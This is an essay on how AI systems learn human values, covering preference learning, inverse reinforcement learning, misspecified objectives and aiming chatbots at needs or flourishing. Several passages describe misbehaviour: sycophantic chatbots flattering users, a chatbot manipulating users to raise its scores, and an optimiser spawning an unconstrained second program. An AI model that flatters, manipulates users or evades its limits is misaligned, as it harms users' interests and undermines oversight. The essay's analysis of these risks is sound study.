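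## What does a machine miss when it learns values only from preferences?

A company that trains a chatbot also combines many people's judgments, often without deciding how. It usually asks people to choose between pairs of answers, and a program infers what they want from their choices, rather than anyone writing down what people value. If this value learning works, values have independence in evidence, meaning that engineers can find out what people value without studying what they need. Independence in use concerns whether a machine can then act on those values without damaging anyone's health.

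### From choices to scores

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train game-playing programs and simulated robots, and in 2022 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic used it to turn language models into assistants. It has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, usually a paid annotator, picks the better one.
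3. Engineers train a reward model on many thousands of these choices, so that it can score answers nobody has rated.
4. They train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores.

The third step usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person picks A is

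P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Suppose a user asks what to do about a headache. One answer recommends water and rest, and scores 2. Another recommends a double dose of painkillers, and scores 1. The formula predicts that annotators will pick the first answer 73% of the time. When an annotator does pick it, training moves the scores slightly further apart. When an annotator picks the double dose, training moves the scores closer together, and by a larger amount, because the formula gave that choice a lower probability.

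Only the difference between scores matters, since scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. A high score therefore means that people preferred an answer to the alternatives, which may all have been bad. The size of the difference reflects how widely people agree, not how much is at stake. If 99% of annotators reject an answer because of a spelling mistake, the formula puts it 4.6 points behind, but the double dose is only one point behind if about a quarter of annotators don't notice the danger.

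Developers have since changed the method, but chatbots still learn from comparisons. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model, and some developers now use other language models as annotators.

### Why she preferred it

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this general approach "preferentist". They attribute four claims to it:

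- People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
- A machine that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- A machine that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They reject all four, mainly because they think people work out what they prefer from their reasons and values, and a preference records only the result. Someone might prefer an answer that recommends a walk because she cares about her health, because she is bored, or because the answer was short. Her preference doesn't show which reason she had, but that reason determines what she will want next time, when it's raining or the advice takes three pages.

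Asking people to compare two options can also produce a preference where there isn't one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without thinking they are equally good. If she thought they were exactly equal, a small bonus such as paid moving expenses should make her choose to move, and it probably wouldn't. But a reward model gives each option a number, which implies that some amount of security is worth exactly as much as her freedom.

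The critique applies less to what developers do than to how they describe it. Annotators mostly judge which answer is more helpful, less harmful or better at following instructions, so they are already applying a standard rather than reporting what would be good for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this point too. They also accept that scores work well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Problems arise when a machine uses those scores as a guide to someone's whole life.

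Researchers who work on aligning AI with human values seldom say what they mean by values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. At least two team members answered the same questions about each paper, so they could check how often they agreed.

| What the papers do | Share of papers | Agreement between readers on the question |
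| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Don't say which people's values they mean | 91% | 80% |
| Treat values as fixed over time | 53% | 51% |

The last figure is nearly useless because the readers agreed only about half the time. The figure for preferences is more reliable, but the selection of papers probably inflated it. Smart and colleagues started with four influential papers, mostly about learning from human preferences, and chose from work published between 2016 and 2024 that cited them, and papers that cite a method often use it. The lack of definitions is easier to believe because *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, reports that definitions of value alignment itself are often shallow or missing.

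In 2022, the OpenAI team was careful to say that it had aligned its model with the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not with human values in any broader sense.

### Three in the morning

A machine can also learn from what people do, without asking them to compare options. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function, a set of scores for situations and actions, that explains it. Early versions assumed that the person acts as well as possible. Most later ones assume that people usually choose what is better for them but sometimes make mistakes, and that large mistakes are rarer than small ones. With two options, this gives the same formula as Bradley and Terry's.

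Suppose the machine sees the novelist writing at her desk at three in the morning and compares two explanations. In the first, writing is worth 3 to her and sleep 1. In the second, sleep is worth 3 and writing 1. The formula gives her an 88% chance of writing under the first explanation and a 12% chance under the second. If the machine started by assigning both explanations equal probability, it now rates the first about seven times as likely as the second. After three such nights, it rates the first about 400 times as likely.

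But perhaps she badly wants to sleep and can't make herself stop. The machine treats mistakes as random, so when she makes the same mistake every night, it assigns a higher and higher probability to her not caring about sleep.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The novelist's nights are therefore compatible with all of these explanations:

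- She values the book above sleep and acts accordingly.
- She values sleep above the book and is bad at acting on it.
- She wants nothing at all and writes out of habit.
- She wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing.
- She hates writing and always picks the option she likes least.

More observation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine can already predict what she would do in every situation, and it still can't identify the right explanation.

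Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, but here the simplest explanations include absurd ones. To get from a sensible explanation to one in which she wants the opposite of everything and always fails to get it, the machine only has to reverse two signs, which adds almost nothing to the explanation's length. A realistic account of her biases is much longer because it has to include many specific facts. In one well-known experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's results depend on measuring complexity in a reasonable programming language, and they offer only informal arguments that realistic explanations are always more complex than absurd ones. Even without that claim,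 simplicity doesn't distinguish someone's goals from their opposites.

People often agree when they interpret each other's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what mistakes they make, which they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone. Some of these assumptions are surely about bodies. A friend who finds the novelist asleep on her manuscript doesn't wonder whether she hates sleep, because the friend knows what a few nights without it do to anyone. So a machine learning the novelist's values from her behaviour may need to know about her needs first, and in that case its evidence about her values isn't independent of those needs.

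Later researchers have tried to supply the missing assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers may be able to avoid the problem by treating many mistakes as the result of limited time and attention. A decision someone thought about for a month would then be better evidence of what she wants than one she made in a hurry. This assumption seems sensible, but designers still have to build it into the machine, and how well someone thinks also depends on how much she has slept.

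### Midas's dinner

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because that included his food. He may have valued food as much as anyone does, but he left it out of his wish. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses his story to introduce a mathematical model of what happens to goods that a specification leaves out.

In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so she can't have unlimited amounts of everything. A machine changes the world step by step to better meet an objective that includes only some of those features.

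Suppose a woman has 12 units of time and effort to divide among achievement, friendship, food and sleep. Each is worth the square root of the units she puts into it. She starts with plenty of food and sleep, and asks a machine to improve her achievements and friendships.

| Stage | Achievement | Friendship | Food | Sleep | What the machine counts | What her life is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
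| Start | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | 6.47 |
| Halfway | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 6.93 |
| End | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first the machine helps her. The best division of the 12 units is an even split, worth 6.93, but the machine goes past it because it can always get a little more achievement by taking a little more of her sleep. If she checks on it only during the first half, she will conclude that it works.

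Under the first theorem, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its minimum when such a process settles down. If any sleep were left, the machine could still convert some of it into achievement. The second theorem gives two conditions for the damage to have no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing feature must be able to fall low enough. The example fails the second condition because food and sleep can't go below zero, so her life can't be worth less than 4.90.

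This is one reason the example understates the machine's error. It values the life of a person with no food at 4.90, which is too high. If each good were worth the logarithm of its amount instead, the even split would be worth 4.39, and cutting food and sleep to a hundredth of a unit each would reduce the total to −5.63. The total would fall without limit as food and sleep approached zero, which better describes a vital need.

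The machine's objective, like Fletcher's list of goods, leaves out health. A machine that treated health as a means would give the woman as much food and sleep as her achievements and friendships required. It would sacrifice any food and sleep beyond that, even if they mattered to her for other reasons.

Adding the missing goods to the list doesn't remove every danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to a machine whose objective includes all the features people care about, and identifies conditions under which optimising that objective can still be catastrophic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a machine can also go wrong by valuing a means for its own sake. Suppose a trip is worth 100 points to someone and she has to save for a hundred days before each one, so travelling earns her about a point a day. A program that learned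 from her saving might assign two points to every day she has money in the bank. It would then score highest by never letting her travel. Similarly, a machine that learned to reward healthy habits for their own sake might keep someone fit but prevent her from doing the things she wanted to be fit for.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine could leave everything its objective doesn't include unchanged, but that is difficult when nobody has a list of those things. Or people could revise the objective regularly, so that it always includes what matters most then. This helps as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. The woman in the example would have to notice by about halfway through that she was getting tired, and still be able to change the machine's instructions.

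### An election nobody called

Training one reward model on many people's choices works like an election. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that such a model ranks answers by the Borda count, a points system for voting.

Suppose annotators rank three answers to a question about insomnia. Sixty per cent rank them X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X would beat either of the others by 60% to 40% in a head-to-head vote. But if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, Y averages 1.4 points, X 1.2 and Z 0.4.

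The same thing happens if we fit Bradley and Terry's formula to the choices, with every pair compared equally often. If Z's score is 0, X's is about 1.24 and Y's about 1.55. The reward model then predicts that people will choose Y over X 58% of the time, although 60% of them choose X. This is the best fit available because the formula treats everyone as making the same judgment with occasional slips, so Y's unanimous victory over Z raises its score above X's.

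Y may well be the right winner, since nobody puts it last and 40% of people put X last. But the company probably didn't choose this rule, and the result depends on which answers it happened to include. If Z had never been in the comparison, X would have won. Arrow's last condition rules out this kind of dependence on other options. The rule also takes no account of how much anyone cares. The minority may have put X last because they dislike its tone, or because it recommends a drug that would be dangerous for them.

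Pooling people's preferences also hides who disagrees. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of a hospital where nurses focus on caring for the whole patient and physicians on accurate diagnosis. If a developer combines their choices, the reward model may match neither profession's priorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a spread of possible scores for each answer, with a wide spread indicating disagreement. In 2024, other researchers began training reward models whose scores vary with the user. These models help when two people want different things from their own assistants, but they don't settle which treatment a hospital should recommend to everybody.

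### Flattery, anger and loneliness

Researchers have begun to test whether people's choices lead machines away from what is good for people. The clearest experiments are about flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading language models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments, randomly assigning a total of 1,604 participants to get flattering or less flattering responses. Some participants imagined being in a conflict, and others discussed a real one from their own lives.

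Participants who got the flattering responses became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on their ratings would therefore make it more flattering. Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and later said this had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

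Cheng and colleagues assigned the responses at random, so their results show that flattery caused the change in attitudes. But they measured what participants intended to do, not whether friendships ended, and some quarrels are probably better left unrepaired. The experiments show people preferring something that undermines one likely part of their well-being, but not that anyone's life went worse overall.

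*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines Twitter's algorithm, which chose posts it predicted users would click on, reply to or share. In early 2023, several hundred users rated the posts it had chosen for them and those they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those posts to the ones in the chronological feed.

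When Milli and colleagues instead ranked posts by whether users said they wanted to see them, the feed contained less anger and hostility but may have become more of an echo chamber. The study mainly shows a gap between two kinds of preference: what people respond to and what they say they want. It only suggests a gap between preference and well-being, because briefly feeling worse about a political party is a small part of how someone's life is going.

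In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI describe a longer trial. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of topic. People who chose to use the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

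If people's use of a chatbot reveals their preferences, the heaviest users preferred something associated with loneliness. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The researchers did randomly assign conversation topics, and the effects were milder. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but somewhat less dependent than people who could choose any topic. The finding about heavy use therefore only suggests that preference and well-being diverge.

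### Asking better questions

A defender of preference learning can point out that all three groups of researchers found the problem by asking people more questions. Cheng and colleagues asked about repairing the relationship as well as the quality of the response, and Milli and colleagues asked what users wanted to see. A developer could train on those answers too. Preferences also include later judgements, as when someone who enjoyed a chatbot's flattery may wish a few days later that it had told her to apologise.

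The same reply applies to the goods that Midas forgot. People don't mention food or sleep when they compare two answers about a novel, but most would object if a machine took either away. The machine could learn this by asking, much as Adler and colleagues asked people to weigh health against happiness. People also have preferences about society. A parent wants her child to do well, and many people want strangers to have enough to eat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe reward functions that give weight to other people's interests, and others meant to capture what a person would want if better informed. They regard both as partial solutions.

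Language models also start with an advantage over a program that only tracks people's movements. Before training on comparisons, they learn from millions of pages in which people explain what they want, regret what they did and describe what happens after a week without sleep. A chatbot is therefore less likely to infer that the novelist hates sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because writing is also behaviour. Learning from it requires assuming that people mostly mean what they write, though few people would object to building in that assumption.

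Richer data would probably close much of the gap, but developers would still have to decide what to ask. They would also have to decide which rating counts when a person's Monday and Friday ratings disagree, since neither rating settles that. Li notes that what people say they prefer often differs from what they do, and that circumstances may prevent them from acting on their values. Favouring the later or calmer opinion seems right when people are rating flattery, but it is less helpful for the malnourished women Nussbaum describes, who calmly believed nothing was wrong. Someone had to know about nutrition before they could ask the questions that would show what these women were missing.

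A machine can also change the preferences it is trying to satisfy. If a chatbot gets high scores for pleasing people, it can keep its scores high by making people easier to please. Training on people's later opinions doesn't prevent this, because the chatbot may have influenced those too. Developers would need a way to tell whether people changed their minds because they learned something or because they were manipulated, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone has a good test for this yet.

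Some effects on a population won't appear in anyone's stated preferences, even if everyone answers honestly. If a chatbot's health advice carried a tiny risk like the one in Kelleher's example, hardly any user would have reason to rate it lower, and someone would have to count deaths to detect the harm. Other harms are large enough for a person to notice but appear too late to affect the training. An annotator can compare two answers about diet in a minute, but it may take twenty years to find out which was better for the user's heart.

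## Can a machine be aimed at needs or flourishing instead?

Developers who don't trust a user's ratings to protect his health could make his health the machine's target instead. Suppose a healthy man asks a chatbot to plan a 21-day water-only fast. A system that only tries to please him would write the plan, while one that aimed at his health would try to talk him out of it. If it aimed at nothing else, it might lie to him or call his sister.

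*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six targets designers could choose. These targets lead to different answers for the man who wants to fast.

| Target | What the machine does |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions | writes the plan exactly as he asked |
| Expressed intentions | writes a plan that serves what he meant, such as losing weight for a wedding |
| Revealed preferences | infers from his three abandoned diets that he would rather eat |
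| Informed preferences | does what he would want if he were rational and knew what weeks without food do to a body |
| Interests or well-being | does what is best for him, whatever he wants |
| Values | does what it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines it |

By "values" Gabriel means moral beliefs, which is narrower than Schwartz's use of the word for things like pleasure and power.

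Gabriel sees a lot of merit in aiming a machine at people's interests. Nobody can observe well-being directly, but researchers can collect evidence about what makes lives go well, and the most widespread accounts include health, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy and relationships. People disagree much less about these than about which goals are rational. A machine that served people's interests wouldn't help them harm themselves. If it took everyone's interests into account, it would also be less likely to harm others on their behalf.

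His objections mostly concern right and wrong. A theft can be in the thief's interest, and punishing an innocent person might be in a whole society's interest if it prevented violence, but a machine should help with neither. A machine that serves many people also needs a way to settle conflicts between them, and its designers have to decide whether animals and future generations count. Some things, such as the natural environment, may also matter apart from anyone's interests.

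Gabriel concludes that designers should look for principles that combine several targets, for example by letting people direct the machine within objective limits. Mill's principle that people may do as they like unless they harm someone else has this form. Since people disagree about morality, Gabriel thinks designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to discover the true moral theory.

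The agreement about well-being that he relies on is real but limited. Nearly everyone accepts that people need food, but that doesn't settle how much weight a machine should give to food when a man has decided to go without it.

### Rats, salt and the family dog

Some researchers would start with biology. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and the value of a situation is the total reward the program can expect from then on. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that human brains work in a similar way. Rewards such as the pleasure of eating act as stand-ins for natural selection, much like Heylighen's selectors. People form concepts that group situations in which they have had rewards, and those concepts come to feel good or bad in themselves. Sotala proposes that these concepts are our values. Some keep their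 appeal after the original reward stops, as Allport thought.

The feelings also depend on the state of the body. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste, but rats that are short of salt like it, and they start wanting it even before they have tasted it while short of salt.

Under Sotala's proposal, a machine would first find out what rewards a particular person, including food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map which concepts carry which feelings, to predict how she would rank different outcomes. So the machine would have to study her needs to discover her values, though those values could be about anything. It would act only if her present values would approve. For example, it couldn't rewire her brain to make her easier to please unless she already approved. With the same approval, it could nudge her towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, which is uncomfortably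 close to Plant's example of the person who chooses to want only to have hair.

Feelings can be a bad guide to needs in the people who most need help. Someone with anorexia may feel proud of being hungry and disgusted by a full plate, and the map would record both feelings. Sotala gives more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, which helps with many compulsions but not with anorexia.

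Sarma and Hay's *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) makes more modest use of biology. It divides human values into what we share with other mammals, what human thinking adds, and what thousands of years of culture have added. For the shared part, it uses Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A machine would start with these as rough assumptions about people and learn the rest by observing people. To illustrate the danger of starting with the wrong assumptions, Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family dog is nutritious but doesn't know that anybody loves it.

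The machine that watched the novelist at her desk had no starting assumptions of this kind. Suppose it had initially assigned a 99% probability to her valuing sleep above writing. After one night of writing, it would still put the odds at about thirteen to one that she valued sleep more. But if it kept treating her mistakes as random, after three nights it would put the odds at about four to one that she valued writing more. Better starting assumptions only delay the error unless the machine also has a better theory of how people make mistakes.

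The seven systems also leave out a lot, such as hunger, thirst and tiredness. They include care and play, but food appears mainly as something animals look for.

### Food and heating

Hunger, unlike ambition, can be satisfied, and eating too much is bad for people. Bodies keep their temperature, water and blood sugar each within a range, a process biologists call homeostasis. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) builds safety tests for AI agents around this idea, using simple simulated grid worlds.

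Suppose a machine has £10 a day to spend on food and heating for an old man. He does best with £3 of food and £5 of heating, and more of either would make him ill. One designer has the machine maximise a sum in which a pound spent on food counts twice as much as a pound spent on heating. Another keeps those weights but uses the square roots of the amounts, so each extra pound counts for less. Pihlakas's approach would be closer to penalising distance from the two targets, for example by minimising (food − 3)² + (heating − 5)².

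| Rule | With £10 to spend | With £6 to spend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise the plain sum | £10 food, no heating | £6 food, no heating |
| Maximise the sum of square roots | £8 food, £2 heating | £4.80 food, £1.20 heating |
| Stay near the targets | £3 food, £5 heating, £2 left over | £2 food, £4 heating |

Only the machine with targets ever leaves money unspent. Taking square roots makes the machine buy some heating, but with £10 it still buys more than twice as much food as the man should eat.

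Someone has to choose the targets. Physiologists can set one for body temperature, but nobody knows the right amount of friendship or achievement, and those may not have an upper limit. The formula also determines how a shortage is shared. With £6, the machine cuts each item by a pound, which is a third of the man's food but a fifth of his heating. To judge whether that is fair to him, we would have to compare the harm of being hungry with the harm of being cold. As Wiggins accepted, judgements about harm depend on some idea of well-being.

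A limited target doesn't guarantee limited effort. A machine that had to keep a man's flat at exactly 20 degrees might spend his savings on spare boilers to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Its designers could make it stop once success was likely enough, but it might still set up a second program without that limit.

The method also gives the user very little say. If the targets describe what his body requires, they stay the same when he decides to live on £1 of food.

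### Survival first

Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, begin with the needs of groups and propose five values: survival, continued existence over generations, society, education and truth. They argue that humanity would die out if it lacked any one of them, and that designers must work out what people need to survive before asking what would help them flourish. As evidence of wide agreement, they sort the United Nations' seventeen Sustainable Development Goals under the first four values and suggest that all seventeen presuppose truth.

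This puts a population-level goal into the specification but requires little of individuals. Hou and Green point out that not everyone has to have children and that people can die in war to protect others, as long as humanity as a whole does what it needs to. They also let each society interpret the five values and organisations turn them into specific rules, such as what counts as a harmless chatbot answer.

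Their main argument is that valuing the opposite of any of the five would be absurd. If people valued extinction and achieved it, nobody would be left to value anything. This shows that valuing requires living people, as a printed poem requires paper, but not that survival is good in itself or matters more than what it makes possible.

If survival has absolute priority, so that no amount of flourishing could justify any extra risk of extinction, we would have to give up even research with a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending the species. Hou and Green may only mean that designers should deal with survival before moving on to flourishing. That is sensible advice for a system that could help someone start a pandemic, but it is little help with the fast, because one man's fast doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

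### Seven scores

*Positive Alignment* recommends that AI systems support human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe. The paper, whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares today's work on AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which studied mental illness much more than what makes a life good. It says that virtues, achievements, satisfied desires and happiness can reinforce one another, so it doesn't choose between the main theories of well-being.

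Under the paper's proposal, users decide for themselves what flourishing is. The paper distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a person authorises the system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. It compares consented guidance to hiring a lawyer, whom clients pay for her judgement as well as her obedience, although they keep the final decision. People who want a machine that only follows instructions could have one.

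Consent makes this very different from a machine that overrides people, but it brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. The malnourished women Nussbaum described saw nothing wrong with their diet, so they would have had no reason to authorise a system to improve it.

Developers who aim at flourishing also have to measure their progress. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,229 questions about seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, mental and physical health, finances, and faith. Some questions have a correct answer. Others ask for advice about realistic situations, and language models acting as experts in each area grade the replies. The grading covers every area the models rate as relevant, so financial advice can lose points for its effect on someone's character.

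The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A model that scores 80 in six areas and 35 in the seventh gets 71, slightly below its ordinary average of 74. If the seventh score drops to 5, the ordinary average is still 69 but the geometric mean falls to 54. A zero in any area makes the overall score zero, so the formula treats every area rather like a vital need.

Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 leading models for the paper, which appeared in July 2025. The best scored 72 out of 100, and none reached an acceptable level in every area. The models did worst on faith, character and meaning. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

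The choice of areas is harder to defend than the arithmetic. Most of them come from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who looked for things that nearly everyone wants and that people want for their own sake. In his view, health meets both conditions. Financial stability is only a means, but he included it because it helps people keep the other goods. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, partly because the Barna Group found that people with an active church connection tend to flourish more. VanderWeele regarded religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not as one of its main components. The Barna finding might justify recommending a church to someone who is looking for one, but it doesn't show that an atheist is missing part of her own good, as she would be if she were ill.

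The test also assesses only what models write. To find out whether their advice helps anyone flourish, researchers would have to follow the people who take it.

### Vitality and joy

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems and institutions such as companies and markets to respond to what people value, without settling in advance what that is. They agree with Zhi-Xuan's earlier paper that preferences leave out people's reasons, but they also find written principles too vague. For example, a chatbot told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, explain only the concepts, or refuse, and the word "helpful" could justify any of these.

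One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value but don't say which values are correct. They might, for example, exclude anything that is merely a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. If a user asked for help with his health, such a system might find that he wanted "vitality and joy" more than the longest possible life.

Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues had already tried a version of this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive questions, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked what people would attend to in choosing a reply, such as whether the words were kind or supportive, rather than whether they were for or against abortion. Each answer became a "values card". Participants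 then judged whether someone who moved from one card to another would have become wiser. The result is a "moral graph", which links each value to the ones people consider wiser in the same situation.

About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, including women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had decided beforehand who the experts were.

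Those figures are impressive for such a divisive subject. But they show that participants liked the process, not that they chose wisely, and all the participants were from one country. Votes about wisdom could also form a cycle, as the three villagers' votes did.

Because the cards exclude mere means, they would rarely include "eating properly", which people mostly do so that they can do other things. A specification made only of these cards could therefore leave out food for much the same reason that Fletcher's list leaves out health. The machine would have to learn from some other source that nobody can live by the remaining values without eating.

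### What the developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and each document combines several of Gabriel's targets. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to look for the goal behind a user's request, respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and give weight to their "long-term flourishing". It describes flattery and support for unhealthy habits as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, which is an informed-desire test. When a legal activity is dangerous only to the user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

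Anthropic is stricter about harm to other people. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives a larger role to instructions. It ranks them by who gave them and includes some prohibitions that neither users nor developers can remove. If an activity puts only the user at risk, the model should balance the user's autonomy against the danger. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that put their safety ahead of other goals. The company wants its models to care about humanity's well-being but not to pursue it as an independent goal, so they should not, for example, decide on their own to report people for wrongdoing.

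So both companies give needs some weight, but neither makes meeting them the goal to maximise. Edelman and colleagues cite the Model Spec as an example of values expressed only as text. Their complaint about vagueness is partly justified, since neither document specifies how much danger is enough to outweigh a given amount of autonomy. But an exact figure would probably be worse, because the same figure would have to apply to both mountaineering and starvation.

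### Twenty-one days

Paternalism is interference with someone's choices for their own good. A man who wants to fast for twenty-one days on water alone is a good test case. The fast can upset the balance of salts in his blood badly enough to stop his heart, and eating normally too soon afterwards can also kill him, but he is an adult making a choice about his own body.

A machine that kept the fasting man's calorie intake near a biological target would be the most paternalistic, because his reasons for fasting wouldn't affect the target. Sotala's machine would be much less paternalistic, since it would consult his own feelings and values, but it might go along with an eating disorder. A machine that followed Hou and Green's five values would leave him alone.

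The flourishing benchmark covers more of his life. If he is fasting for religious reasons, a plan might gain points for faith and meaning while losing them for health. But the benchmark uses a geometric mean, which makes it hard for even a high score on meaning to make up for a very low score on health. A model trained to do well on it would probably discourage him from fasting, however devout he was.

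Under consented guidance, the answer depends on what he has already agreed to. If he once had an eating disorder and asked the system to stop him from starving himself again, refusing the plan would respect his earlier decision. It is hard to say whether that decision should take priority over his current one, but at least he made both.

A system like the one Edelman and colleagues describe would ask the man what he hopes the fast will do for him. His answer may reveal a safer way to get it. Sarma and Hay give the example of two friends, one who wants Indian food and one who wants Italian. If the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, they can go to a Thai restaurant. If the man wants to feel closer to God, a shorter fast with some food in the evenings might be enough. A safer substitute won't work for a hunger striker, whose protest depends on the danger.

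A machine can also take his need for food into account without making it the goal. If the goal were to get him fed, the machine would have a reason to do whatever made him eat, including frightening him with invented statistics. If his need only sets a limit, the machine refuses to write the plan and does nothing more. If his need is a reason to give advice, the machine explains the fast's likely effects on him, asks about medicines and past eating disorders, suggests that a doctor monitor him, and leaves the decision to him.

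When an adult understands the risk of what he wants to do, advising him is usually better than refusing to help. If he wants to fast, for example, refusing doesn't stop him, and may leave him without information about when to stop. Griffin's scholars, who preferred books to exercise equipment, would presumably want a machine to mention their health once and then order the books.

But a chatbot rarely knows whom it is advising. Suppose a thousand people send the same request. Most are curious or will give up on the second day, a few have fasted before under medical supervision, and forty have an eating disorder. Anthropic recommends this sort of exercise to Claude. A detailed plan might please most of the thousand and kill one of the forty. The best reply to the man therefore depends partly on who else sends the same request, so nobody could work it out from his values alone. The chatbot can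 withhold the plan for their sake without being paternalistic towards him, much as a pharmacist can limit how many painkillers any customer buys.

A few questions would help the machine to tell these people apart, although people with eating disorders often hide them.

Mild advice also has more influence when it reaches many users. If one doctor disapproves of fasting, a patient can ask another. But more than a billion people use AI systems directly each month, according to *Positive Alignment*. A slight bias towards caution, repeated across those conversations, could make an unusual religious practice rarer without anyone deciding that it should be.

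In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the philosopher John Tasioulas argues that how people reach decisions, and whether they take part in them, matters as well as the outcome. This objection applies even to a machine whose advice is always right. If the man's good includes running his own life, a machine that arranged a perfectly healthy life for him would leave out part of that good. Likewise, even if engineers found the right biological targets or the right seven areas of life for a whole population, its members could fairly complain that nobody had consulted them.

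I think Tasioulas is right about this, but people can take part in a decision about their needs only if some of those needs are already met. Someone in the third week of a fast may be too confused to judge whether to continue. If the machine is going to help him, it should agree with him on the first day about when to stop relying on his judgment.
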